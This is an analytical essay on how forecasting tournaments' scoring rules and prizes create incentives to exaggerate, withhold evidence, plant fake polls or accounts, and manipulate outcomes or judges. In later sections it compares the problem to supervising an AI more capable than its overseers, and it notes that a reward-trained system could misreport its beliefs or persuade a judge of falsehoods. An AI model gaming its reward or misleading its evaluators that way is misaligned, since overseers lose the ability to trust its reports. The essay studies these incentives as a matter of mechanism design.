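If the IARPA tournament rewarded the wrong forecasts, some of its published findings may be partly wrong. Sempere and Lawsen were particularly concerned about extremizing, which means pushing an aggregate forecast away from 50%. The Good Judgment Project searched for the aggregation methods that scored best, and a search like that will also find methods that exploit a flaw in the score.

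In one example, an event has a 60% chance of happening by the middle of a question's scheduled period and no chance after that. Under the flawed rule, an honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.168 (lower is better), while an extremized forecast of 75% gets 0.150. Under an ordinary Brier score, the honest forecast would do better, with 0.240 against 0.263. An analyst who saw only the flawed scores would conclude that extremizing had made the forecast more accurate.

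But extremizing also lowers low probabilities, and on questions that can only resolve "yes" early, the flawed rule rewards raising them. If the chance in the example were 30%, the best report under the flawed rule would be 46%. Extremizing the 30% forecast to 15% would worsen the expected score from 0.18 to 0.22. So the flaw is unlikely to be the main reason extremizing worked. If it were, it would also be hard to explain why extremizing did not help the superforecaster teams, whose forecasts were scored the same way.

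Sempere and Lawsen are unsure how large the effect was but "subjectively estimate it to be small". They think that even if the flaw gave the Good Judgment Project an advantage of 10% to 20%, the project would still have won, since by Good Judgment's figures its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team. Anyone with the daily forecasts could measure the effect by rescoring them under the repaired rule.

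### Whether forecasters respond

A flaw in the formula distorts forecasts only if people respond to it, deliberately or otherwise. Sempere and Lawsen found a possible example on Good Judgment Open, in a question about whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. They thought the consensus probability started far too high, as the flawed formula would encourage. Prayut had been in office for 2,346 days, and an estimate based only on that record puts his chance of leaving in the next six months at about 7%. They didn't think forecasters had exaggerated on purpose. However, the 7% estimate ignores the news, and one question isn't enough to establish what caused the forecasts.

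Metaculus, which uses the repaired rule, provides much better data. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) argue in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate even there, because they receive points as soon as a question resolves and prefer to have them sooner. The mathematics is the same as before, with impatience in place of the faulty weight. If an event can only happen early and a forecaster values a point now at 1.5 times a point at the deadline, her best report is 1.5 times the odds she believes, so a belief of 10% becomes a report of about 14%.

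Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 questions whose answer would come on a fixed date with 798 that could resolve "yes" early. They studied the 202 forecasters who had answered at least 40 questions of each kind. On the fixed-date questions, these people were almost perfectly calibrated: events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. On questions that could resolve early, events that happened 70% of the time had received an average forecast of 79%. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared the two kinds of question within each forecaster and balanced the topics.

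The exaggeration seems well established, but impatience is only one possible cause. An increase from 70% to 79% multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Half of the forecasts looked no more than 118 days ahead, so for impatience to produce that increase, forecasters would have to value a point now at least 60% more than the same point a few months later. That is a lot of impatience, and people may simply expect change too readily.

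Hoga and Lehmann doubt that a bias in judgment explains the gap, because forecasts were too low on questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. But a person who expects too much change would make both errors. Their results do show that exaggeration on Good Judgment Open is not necessarily due to its scoring rule, because forecasters exaggerate in the same direction on a site that has already fixed that rule.

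### A randomised test

An experiment could separate these causes. Organisers would assign forecasters at random to the flawed rule or the repaired one, give both groups the same questions, and compare their reports day by day. Any general tendency to expect change would affect both groups equally. Organisers would pay everyone on the same later date, so that an early resolution brought no earlier reward. They would also need to split each group into several crowds that could not see one another's forecasts, or exaggeration could spread by copying.

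Fixed-date questions would serve as a check, because the two rules give the same incentives there and the groups should agree. Questions that could only resolve "no" early should push the flawed-rule group in the opposite direction. Some events could be artificial, such as draws from an urn with known contents, so that the organisers knew the honest answer. If the honest answer was 10%, the report with the highest expected score under the flawed rule was 74%, and the group's average was 42%, forecasters would have moved halfway from the first figure to the second.

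The timing of the drift would show whether people had found the flaw through their scores or by working out the formula. On the two-week question, an exaggerator does slightly worse than an honest forecaster nine times in ten, and much better the tenth time. In about a third of all runs of ten such questions, the event never happens and exaggeration never helps. On the question with a 60% chance in the first half, exaggeration helps six times in ten. People who learn from their scores should therefore start to exaggerate on the 60% question first, while people who have worked out the formula should exaggerate from the beginning, and most on the two-week question. Organisers could test this by explaining the formula to some forecasters and showing others only their scores.

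The comparison should use the probabilities forecasters report, because their scores are noisy. In *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), over 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of outscoring one who reports the true probabilities.

The same experiment could repeat the IARPA vote. After some months, the organisers would explain both rules to the crowds scored under the flawed one and let them choose which to use for the remaining questions. Before voting, half of these crowds would see how the change would affect their members' ranks. If they rejected the change more often than the other half, the organisers would know that people had voted to protect their ranks.

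## Prizes, hidden information and manipulated outcomes

Even under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast may not be the best way to win a cash prize, a place on a leaderboard or the superforecaster title. Forecasters can also gain without predicting better, by hiding evidence from rivals, planting false evidence or interfering with the outcome.

### A prize for first place

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event is 70% likely, and the best Brier score wins the only prize. If everyone reports 70%, they tie, and each has a 10% chance of winning the tie-break. But a forecaster who reports 71% while the others stay honest beats them all whenever the event happens, so she wins 70% of the time. Her expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.0001. Even reporting 69% would give her a better chance than honesty, because she would win the 30% of the time that the event didn't happen.

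Her rivals can work this out too. If they all try to outdo each other, one stable result is that seven report 100% and three report 0%. Everyone is then back to a 10% chance, and nobody can improve it by switching. The platform can no longer learn anything from the individual forecasts, although their mean is still 70%.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) modelled two forecasters who care both about their own score and about beating each other. It found that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. Suppose one forecaster believes 80% and knows her rival will report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only when the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 91%, she raises her chance of winning to 80% and worsens her expected Brier score by 0.012. She should therefore exaggerate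 if winning is worth more to her than 0.02 Brier points.

At least one prizewinner has described doing something similar. Kaggle, a site that hosts data science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. The 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize", as *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* recounts. So the stakes of an ordinary contest are high enough to produce this kind of distortion. His approach also supports the premise that forecasters are inventive, although he used statistical models rather than judgment.

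A forecaster's best strategy depends on her rank. *Who has the best probabilities?* predicts that in a winner-takes-all contest, those in second or third place would stop reporting their true probabilities in the last few games. Someone who believed two outcomes had chances of 55% and 45% might enter 100% for the more likely one to try to overtake the leader.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. Suppose she knows the more likely outcome of every event and is right 90% of the time, while her only rival knows nothing and always reports 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins only if she is right about more than 70% of the events. If she reports 70%, she needs to be right about only slightly more than 60%. Over 11 events, reporting 70% instead of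 90% raises her chance of winning from 98.1% to 99.7%.

Monroe and colleagues prove that having many questions in a contest does not make forecasters roughly honest when one of them knows far more than the rest, though many people had assumed it would. They also show that two forecasters will be approximately honest if each thinks she could win and neither can predict the other's reports well, which may be closer to a real tournament.

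### Simulated tournaments

Sempere and Lawsen measured the temptation by simulating a tournament of five questions with numerical answers. In the simulation, a perfect predictor, who knew the exact probability distribution behind every answer, competed against 30 less accurate forecasters. The tournament used Metaculus's scoring rule at the time and gave prizes to the top three.

When the forecaster reported her forecasts honestly, she finished in the top three in 13.46% of the runs, not much more than the 9.7% she could expect from luck alone. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%. The best distortion moved her central estimate by 50 units on a question whose typical spread was about 20, so she was betting on an unlikely outcome. When she could distort her forecasts on two questions, she finished in the top three in at most 17.3% of the runs.

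Sempere and Lawsen ran each strategy 5,000 times. The gap between 16.2% and 17.3% is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between 13.46% and 16.2% is nearly four times its standard error, but it is probably somewhat overestimated, because they tried many distortions and reported the best one, which favours strategies that did well by chance.

In this simulation, there was much less to gain from distorting one question once the contest had about ten of them. But in a larger simulated contest, with 100 participants, 30 questions and prizes for the top five, the perfect predictor won a prize only about 10% of the time. Forecasters whose central estimates were somewhat off could win one about 15% of the time, even if they were unskilled.

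Sempere and Lawsen also simulated ten yes-or-no questions. The most successful participants were skilled forecasters who randomly changed their most uncertain forecast to 0% or 100%. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly did worst, reaching the top five less often than even the unskilled group.

Luck affects who wins even when forecasters are honest. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated large tournaments and found that the winner is less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the few best forecasters. A platform that gives titles to its top scorers will therefore promote some people who were lucky or who deliberately took risks, along with the skilled ones.

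### Drawing lots for the prize

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, by Jens Witkowski and four co-authors, proves that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Ten yes-or-no questions, for example, have only 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. A forecaster's reports determine the set of combinations in which she wins. There are finitely many such sets but infinitely many possible reports, so some dishonest reports must do exactly as well as honest ones.

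Witkowski and his co-authors get around this with a lottery. For a single question with n forecasters, it works like this:

1. The platform gives each forecaster a score of 1 minus her Brier score, so that higher is better and every score lies between 0 and 1.
2. It subtracts the average score of all the other forecasters.
3. It divides the difference by n and adds the result to 1/n. This is the forecaster's chance of winning.
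4. It draws the winner at random, using these chances.

As a formula,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (her score − average score of the others)

The chances always add up to one because whatever one forecaster gains, the others lose. The subtraction comes from Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). A forecaster can't affect her rivals' scores, so she maximises her chance by maximising her own expected score, which requires honest reporting. Making each chance proportional to the forecaster's score would be simpler, but the platform would have to divide by a total that depends on the outcome, which would again distort the incentives.

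The table returns to the ten forecasters who all believe 70%, and shows how one of them does if the other nine are honest.

| Her report | Chance of winning if the best score wins | Chance of winning in the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 30% | 9.999% |
| 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 71% | 70% | 9.999% |
| 100% | 70% | 9.1% |

The drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. In a contest with n people, no forecaster's chance of winning can be more than 2/n, which is 2% with 100 people. In a contest of that size, someone whose expected Brier score was 0.05 better than the others' average, a large advantage, would have a 1.05% chance instead of 1%. Averaging the chances over many questions preserves the incentive to report honestly but doesn't raise the 2/n limit.

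A second version holds a separate lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win, provided the questions are independent and forecasters treat them as independent. But with 30 forecasters, the one with the 0.05 advantage would win only 3.5% of the lotteries, against 3.3% for a typical rival. Her expected lead over that rival would reach twice its standard error only after about 96,000 questions, and the IARPA tournament asked only about 100 a year.

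*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo and colleagues, 2021) offers a compromise that adds random noise to the choice of winner. It needs far fewer questions, and forecasters report something close to their true beliefs. In *WOMAC* (2025), Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues said they knew of no meaningful competition that had used either method, and partly blamed the randomness. However, the Cultivate Labs developer who replied to the 2020 post by Sempere and Lawsen said his company had tried some form of random reward and it "seemed somewhat helpful", though he gave no figures.

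Srinivasan and colleagues propose removing luck from the scores instead. Their method compares each person's forecasts with a weighted combination of everyone else's, using the outcomes only to work out which combination was most accurate. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% doesn't get a bad score for it. On real forecasting data, the method predicted people's later accuracy better than the standard contest did, but Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that it makes forecasters honest.

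Platforms can also spread the money more widely, as Metaculus does. But Metaculus bases prizes on the squares of forecasters' totals, which still rewards some exaggeration. The expected value of a square is the square of the expected total plus its variance, so a riskier set of forecasts can have a slightly higher expected prize. Suppose a forecaster expects to finish on 1,000 points and believes an event is 70% likely, while everyone else says 50%. If her share of the pool is small, she maximizes her expected prize by reporting about 72%. This raises the expected prize by only about 0.02%, so she has little reason to exaggerate. Someone who expects a total near zero has more to gain from gambling, because negative totals carry no penalty.

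None of these methods helps much if people care mainly about reputation. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can enter many competitions and publicise only their best results. They suggest keeping winners anonymous, although the platform might then have to offer more money to make up for the lost prestige.

### Keeping evidence from rivals

When a platform scores forecasters against one another, anyone who shares a good argument helps their rivals. Suppose a forecaster has evidence that puts an event at 90%, while everyone else is at 60%. If she forecasts 90% and keeps the evidence to herself, her expected Peer score on Metaculus is about 23 points. If she publishes it and everyone moves to 90%, her expected score falls to zero. But the crowd's expected Brier score improves from 0.18 to 0.09, which serves the platform's goal of accurate forecasts.

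Sempere and Lawsen found that the ten highest-ranked Metaculus forecasters commented on a median of 9% of the questions they answered, with individual rates from 0.7% to 60%. One of the ten told them that he commented less than he used to, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because he had realised that "it's better for me not to share". Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, and after a thin first round the organisers required everyone to publish at least three comments.

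The comment rates are weaker evidence than the forecaster's explanation. People may stay silent because they are busy, and cash prizes were still new on Metaculus in 2021, so most of the silence probably had little to do with money. A better test would compare how often the same people commented on similar questions with and without prizes. Still, forecasters don't need high stakes to withhold information, because withholding it takes no effort and breaks no rule.

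Sempere and Lawsen also worry that if some forecasters share information and others only read it, the readers will tend to overtake the sharers in the rankings over time. The sharers may expect this and stop sharing, or share only among themselves.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open cannot hide everything, because their probabilities are visible. If someone with a good record enters 100% and leaves the comment box blank, others can guess that she knows something. The Cultivate Labs developer similarly said that a misleading rationale would not match the forecaster's own probability.

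Paying forecasters for upvotes on their comments would give them a reason not to upvote their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen planned to test a different reward, which would multiply a forecaster's score on a question if judges found her comment useful. A persuasive comment would then earn little if the forecast was bad. But the judges would have to decide before the outcome was known, or the multiplier could depend on the outcome and make the score improper.

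### A score for collaboration

Sempere and Lawsen also proposed a formula that would reward forecasters for improving the crowd's forecast:

S = α × Brier(forecaster) + β × Brier(aggregate) − γ × Brier(prior)

The prior is a starting probability supplied by the organisers, and α, β and γ are weights. Lower scores are better. Sempere and Lawsen say the rule is proper and leave the proof to the reader.

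The formula encourages sharing. A forecaster's own Brier score no longer depends on how her rivals do, so helping them doesn't hurt her, and she gains when the aggregate improves. The prior doesn't affect her incentives because she can't change it.

But the rule is not proper if her own forecast is part of the aggregate, as it normally would be. Suppose α and β are both 1, the aggregate is the mean of ten forecasts, and she believes 70% while the other nine average 50%. An honest report brings the mean to only 52%. By exaggerating, she can pull it closer to what she believes, and a small exaggeration does almost no harm to her own score. If p is her belief, c is the others' average and w is her weight in the aggregate, her best report is

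r* = p + βw(1 − w)(p − c) / (α + βw²)

In the example, this comes to 71.8%. With only two forecasters it would be 74%. If the organisers valued collaboration more and set β to 10, the best report in the group of ten would be 86%. So the distortion is small in a large crowd, but it grows with the reward for collaboration.

The organisers could fix this by leaving each forecaster's own number out of the aggregate they use to score her. They would also have to hide individual forecasts until everyone had answered, or she could still exaggerate to pull the others towards her belief. Forecasters could share evidence in the meantime, and each would have a reason to share it honestly.

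Even the repaired rule works only if the platform pays people S directly. If the platform used the original formula to rank people for a fixed prize, the aggregate term would be the same for everyone and would not affect the ranking. But if it pays out S, it can't know the total cost in advance, and Sempere and Lawsen expect funders to dislike that.

### Planting false evidence

Forecasters can also change what their rivals believe. Sempere and Lawsen take their examples from PredictIt, a US site where people bet on politics by buying shares that pay $1 if an event happens. In July 2017, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. The next day, shares in Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then recovered to 70. Someone who knew the poll was coming could have bet against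 her at 78 cents and made up to 15 cents a share.

It isn't clear that anybody did. The firm denied in a statement that it had intended to move the market, and the political scientist Michael McDonald thought its creators mainly wanted to fool journalists. Another outfit, CSP Polling, claimed to have polled several elections that year and kept publishing after the news site FiveThirtyEight identified it as fake.

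PredictIt limited how much people could bet, so large stakes were not necessary. A fake poll is cheap to make, and a tournament prize could easily cover the cost. But a fake poll would help a tournament forecaster less than it would help a gambler. A gambler can profit from a price that is wrong for an hour, whereas a tournament platform averages scores over weeks. If rivals were fooled for two days of a 100-day question, their scores would hardly change.

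Fake accounts would be more effective. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who makes bad forecasts from many extra accounts so that she looks better by comparison. Suppose she and 20 others correctly put an event at 70%, which gives her a Peer score of zero. If she adds five fake accounts that all say 1%, her expected score rises to about 52 points. This takes almost no effort, so tournament stakes are high enough to make it worthwhile unless the platform is good at catching it. Good Judgment Open's use of the median offers some protection, because a few extreme forecasts hardly move it.

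### Forecasts that change the event

A published forecast can affect the event itself. Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance of spreading if nobody expects trouble, and every 10 points of published probability prompt enough precautions to cut that chance by 5 points. If the platform publishes 80%, the true chance falls to 40%. If it then publishes 40%, people relax and the chance rises to 60%. The only forecast that remains accurate after publication is about 53%.

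Even a proper scoring rule can reward inaccurate forecasts when a forecast helps make itself come true. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run if everyone expects calm, and each 10 percentage points of published probability adds 8 points to that chance by frightening depositors. The only accurate forecast is 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If a single forecaster's number sets the public's expectations, she can improve her expected score to 0.10 by publishing either 0%, which lowers the chance of a run to 10%, or 100%, which raises it to 90%. The scoring rule gives her no reason to prefer 0%, although publishing 100% makes a run nine times as likely.

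The danger of manipulation depends less on the size of the prize than on the size of the forecast's audience. In an ordinary tournament, one forecaster among hundreds has little effect on the published number, so she can't use it to influence the outcome. The danger grows if governments start acting on a platform's forecasts, or if people come to rely on a single forecaster, human or AI.

A forecaster with enough power could also make a prediction and then cause it to come true. Sempere's 2020 list of alignment failures includes forecasting that a company will rise in value because one plans to buy it and sell off its unproductive parts, and forecasting a terrorist attack and then committing it. The Metaculus Cup's $5,000 pool, divided among many people, would not pay for much of this. It might be enough for events that are easy to bring about, such as a petition reaching a certain number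 of signatures, but platforms can avoid asking about those.

### Pressure on the person who reports the result

Changing the report of an event can be easier than changing the event. On 10 March 2026, an Iranian ballistic missile came down in woodland near the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, wrote that it had hit open ground and injured nobody. Users of Polymarket, a site where people bet on world events, had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. An intercepted missile did not count under the rules, so Fabian's report could decide the bet.

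The Swedish business newspaper Realtid describes what happened next in *Pressades att ändra nyhet* ("Pressured to change a news story"), based on Fabian's account. People wrote to him claiming that Israel had intercepted the missile and that only fragments had fallen. One person circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to admit a mistake. Another threatened his life, mentioned his home and family, and said his report would cost them $900,000. Fabian left the story unchanged and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. He worried that other journalists might give in if gamblers offered them a share of the winnings.

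Tournament prizes are much smaller. The man who threatened Fabian claimed he stood to lose 180 times the entire prize pool of the Metaculus Cup. CBS News reported in *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) that Polymarket users had bet more than $1 billion on military decisions and outcomes that year by mid-May. A tournament forecaster might argue with the platform's staff about a resolution or email a reporter to ask for a correction, since both are free, but she seems unlikely to threaten someone over a few hundred dollars.

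This is a problem for using tournaments as a test ground. Failure in a tournament does little harm because the stakes are low, but low stakes also keep people from trying the most harmful strategies. If nobody tampers with the results of a $5,000 contest, that is only weak evidence of how the same reward scheme would perform with millions at stake.

Organisers could study the milder forms safely by using invented questions. An actor would play the official who announces the results, and forecasters would be free to write to him. His announcement would determine the prizes in half of the groups, while the other half would be paid according to a sealed record that he couldn't change. If only the first half tried to mislead or bribe him, the organisers would know that the reward had caused it, and they could raise the prize to see how much money it took to prompt such attempts.

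## Rewarding forecasts when no outcome will arrive

All the rewards described so far depend on somebody eventually reporting what happened. Nobody can do so in time for questions about the next century, or at all for questions about the effects of a policy that no government adopted. Historians may never agree on whether English law helped bring about the industrial revolution. For such questions, a platform can only reward people for agreeing with somebody's judgement.

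Of the problems a forecasting platform faces, rewarding forecasts when no outcome will arrive is the most similar to supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisor. In both cases, people can reward only what looks right to them.

Conditional questions don't solve the problem. A platform could ask how many people will die if the government mandates masks and how many if it doesn't, then score whichever forecast turns out to apply. But Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that governments may be more likely to mandate masks when an epidemic is bad. Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be severe or mild, and a mandate would cut deaths by 10% either way, from 400,000 to 360,000 if it is severe and from 100,000 to 90,000 if it is mild. If the chance of a mandate is 80% in the severe case and 20% in the mild one, honest forecasters should predict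 306,000 deaths with a mandate and 160,000 without. Anyone who took the difference as the mandate's effect would wrongly conclude that it causes 146,000 additional deaths.

### Predicting a trusted judge

In 2018 Ozzie Gooen proposed a scheme called prediction-augmented evaluation. Suppose people trust a reviewer named Samantha to grade research papers from 1 to 10, but she has time for only a few. Forecasters predict the grade she would give each of 100 papers. At the end of the month, the organisers pick 10 papers at random for Samantha to review and score the forecasters on those 10. Readers can treat the forecasts for the other 90 as estimates of the grades she would have given.

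Because Samantha reviews so few papers, she can take much more care over each. Gooen imagined a reviewer spending 40 hours on a paper instead of 4. He preferred the judge to be an organisation, since individuals may well drop out after a few years. He also thought AI systems might learn to make the predictions once people had made enough of them.

Random selection gives forecasters a reason to report honestly on every paper because they don't know which ones Samantha will review. If she reviews a share q of the papers, a forecaster's expected score on each paper is q times what it would be if she reviewed them all. Multiplying a proper score by a constant doesn't change which report is best. The early-closing flaw on Good Judgment Open also multiplied scores by a weight, but that weight depended on the outcome.

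A small q weakens the incentive to work hard. Suppose an hour of research would earn a forecaster an extra $5 on a paper that Samantha was certain to review. If she reviews one paper in ten, the same hour earns 50 cents on average, so the organisers have to make the payments ten times as large to get the same effort. Samantha can keep reviewing ten papers however many the forecasters cover, but the prize money has to grow with the number covered.

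Gooen also considered letting the judge pick the forecasts that looked most doubtful. This could catch more errors, but it lets forecasters influence whether they are scored. Suppose the reward for each checked forecast is 1 minus its Brier score, and the judge checks every claim with a forecast above 50% but only a tenth of the rest. A forecaster who thinks a claim is 40% likely to be true can expect a reward of 0.076 for reporting 40%, but about 0.75 for reporting 51%.

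A random sample gives a fair estimate of the forecasters' average accuracy, but it can miss a rare, serious error. If one forecast in 100 is badly wrong, a sample of ten has a 90% chance of missing it. The organisers of a later trial worried about a similar case, in which forecasters predict a venture capitalist's decisions. Forecasters who always predict "no investment" might be right 99 times in 100 and still miss the one company that would have made most of the money.

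### Ten claims about the industrial revolution

Gooen and others tried the scheme in 2019. They took the mechanism from iterated amplification, an alignment proposal by Paul Christiano. In that proposal, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants, and developers train a new system to predict those answers. The new system then helps the person answer harder questions.

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes the trial. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Western Europe and spent three minutes making a first guess about each. One claim was that the law in Britain had favoured industry more than the law on the continent. Forecasters predicted how credible she would find each claim after about 45 minutes of research.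 She and the forecasters answered with a spread of probabilities over the range from 0% to 100%, instead of a single number. The organisers then drew eight claims at random, and Van Nostrand spent six hours judging them.

The 19 forecasters came mainly from a mailing list for people interested in forecasting experiments, and some were about as skilled as superforecasters. Their average prediction had a logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly what someone gets for putting 70% on an event that happens. A group of online crowdworkers scored about −4, and so did Van Nostrand's own first guesses. That is roughly the score for giving only 5% to an event that happens. (These comparisons imply logarithms to base 2, so the scores are not on the same scale as the natural logarithms used earlier.)

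The gap probably overstates how much the forecasters knew. A logarithmic score heavily penalises a narrow forecast in the wrong place, and one of the organisers' explanations was that most of the improvement came from forecasters expressing more uncertainty than Van Nostrand had in her three-minute guesses. The first two predictions on each claim produced most of the improvement. The companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, mentions two smaller trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, in which the average prediction predicted her verdicts poorly.

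Using the forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, even without counting the organisers' time. The benefit-cost ratio was 73%, meaning that money spent on the forecasters bought 73% as much information as the same money spent on her. Together, these figures imply that the forecasters supplied about 88% as much information as she did. Adding more claims wouldn't by itself lower the cost per claim, because the rewards would have to grow too. The method is most useful when the judge has no time left, or when her time is much more expensive than the forecasters'.

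The organisers described the project as an exploration. They added the crowdworkers only after the first group had finished, and didn't tell these workers who would judge the claims. They doubled the payments after seeing the results, because the original scoring had been too harsh.

A more serious weakness is that Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments before she reached her verdicts. The organisers had removed the predictions and opinions but left in the sources and models. By her rough estimate, the comments saved her up to an hour per claim. But they also let forecasters influence the verdicts they were predicting. When she later saw the full predictions, she didn't change any verdicts. She also spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later, and her answers remained consistent. Her verdicts were therefore probably not careless, but they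 could still be wrong.

### Predicting other forecasters

Karger and colleagues replaced the judge with a second group of forecasters. Reciprocal scoring works as follows:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Both teams answer the same questions.
3. Each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the median answer of the other team.

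If every forecaster expects the others to aim for accuracy, each should aim for it too. The 2021 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people can converge on without talking to one another.

But people can converge on other answers too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always works hard, and that anyone who works hard will arrive at 500 million, then 500 million is the only answer all three can agree on.

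Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Leaving out the cost of effort, a forecaster tries to minimise

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²

Here f is her forecast, θ is the truth, m is the average forecast of the others, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize. Her best forecast is an average of what she thinks is true and what she thinks the others will say, weighted in proportion to α and π. Because the model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased and independent, she has no reason to expect the others to differ from her in either direction, so both parts of the average equal her own estimate. She reports that estimate honestly, and a bigger prize gives her more reason to gather better evidence.

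### Two experiments

In the first experiment, 1,284 people from an online survey platform answered ten questions in June 2021 about the last day of that month, such as what the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney would be. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people who came closest to the actual outcomes, and in another, to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the researchers picked the winners at random. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale where lower is better.

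| Basis for the prizes | Error of the central estimate | Error across all five estimates per question |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the central estimates, predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the outcomes. On the second measure, which also covers the high and low estimates that participants gave to show their uncertainty, the reciprocal group improved on the lottery group only about two thirds as much as the outcome group did.

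These participants were predicting an expert panel, so the experiment is closer to the trusted-judge method than to two teams predicting each other. They also don't seem to have predicted the panel especially well. For new COVID-19 cases in India, the superforecasters' median was 75,362, while the reciprocal group's was 121,739. The group whose prizes depended on outcomes was slightly closer, at 118,030. Most participants probably answered the questions as well as they could. Organisers would welcome that, but the experiment doesn't show how people would behave if they knew the panel's habits and could exploit them.

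The second experiment used two real teams. In August 2020, about two dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies or packages of policies, assuming each took effect immediately. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the orders were identical, was 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for deaths in 2021, for which the teams considered only five of the policies. In their combined forecasts, the teams favoured a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to save more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

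This agreement suggests that the method gives stable answers, but they could still be wrong, because the teams worked separately but could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. The teams also forecast total deaths if policy did not change suddenly, which allows a partial check. For 2020 their median forecast was 280,000, and just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was 110,212, but the United States had recorded just under 317,000 deaths by 29 September. The forecasters had given about a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in the whole year.

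The experiment had no group paid for accuracy against actual outcomes, so nobody knows whether such forecasters would have done better. The ranking of the policies may also be right even though the totals were wrong. But the result shows that two skilled teams can predict each other's forecasts and still be badly mistaken.

### When everyone else is wrong

Suppose one forecaster had seen the danger in August 2020. She puts the chance of more than 200,000 deaths in 2021 at 80%, but she knows that everyone else trusts models that imply 20%. Both a trusted judge and the median member of the other team would say 20%. The table compares her expected penalty under three rewards.

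| Her report | Squared distance from the judge's verdict | Squared distance from the other team's median | Expected Brier score against the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Scoring a forecaster against the judge's verdict or the other team's median rewards her for repeating an error they share. The platform's operators lose the information they most need, and they can't tell from her report that anything is missing.

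Reciprocal scoring has a further difficulty, which follows from the model above. If the forecaster thinks the others are wrong by an amount b, her best report moves towards their error by

b × π / (α + π)

If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, she reports the midpoint, 50%. A bigger prize encourages her to do more research, but it also makes her hide more of what she finds.

Karger and colleagues recognised that forecasters might expect other forecasters to be biased, so they recruited people with such good records that nobody would have a reason to expect a particular bias. They also considered a forecaster with a piece of evidence that others might miss. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only about 0.5%. But that team's median will hardly move unless whoever finds the evidence also convinces a large part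 of the team.

The forecasters' accounts suggest that the incentive affected them. After the COVID-19 tournament, 19 of them completed an anonymous survey, and seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs. The average difference was about 15%. Seven also said they had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate". These were skilled forecasters in a research project about an epidemic, and many of them presumably cared about the truth. A system trained only on the reward would not have that motive to report its beliefs accurately.

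A forecaster scored against a judge's verdict can also try to change the judge's mind. Suppose a comment from her has an even chance of moving the judge from 20% to 80%. If the platform rewards only closeness to the verdict, she is better off saying nothing, because the comment would make the verdict harder to predict. Her best report would then be 50%, and her expected penalty would rise from zero to 0.09.

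If the platform instead pays her for beating rivals who can't see her comment, she has a good reason to correct the judge. The rivals still report 20%, so their expected penalty rises to 0.18, twice hers. But she would gain just as much by persuading the judge of something false.

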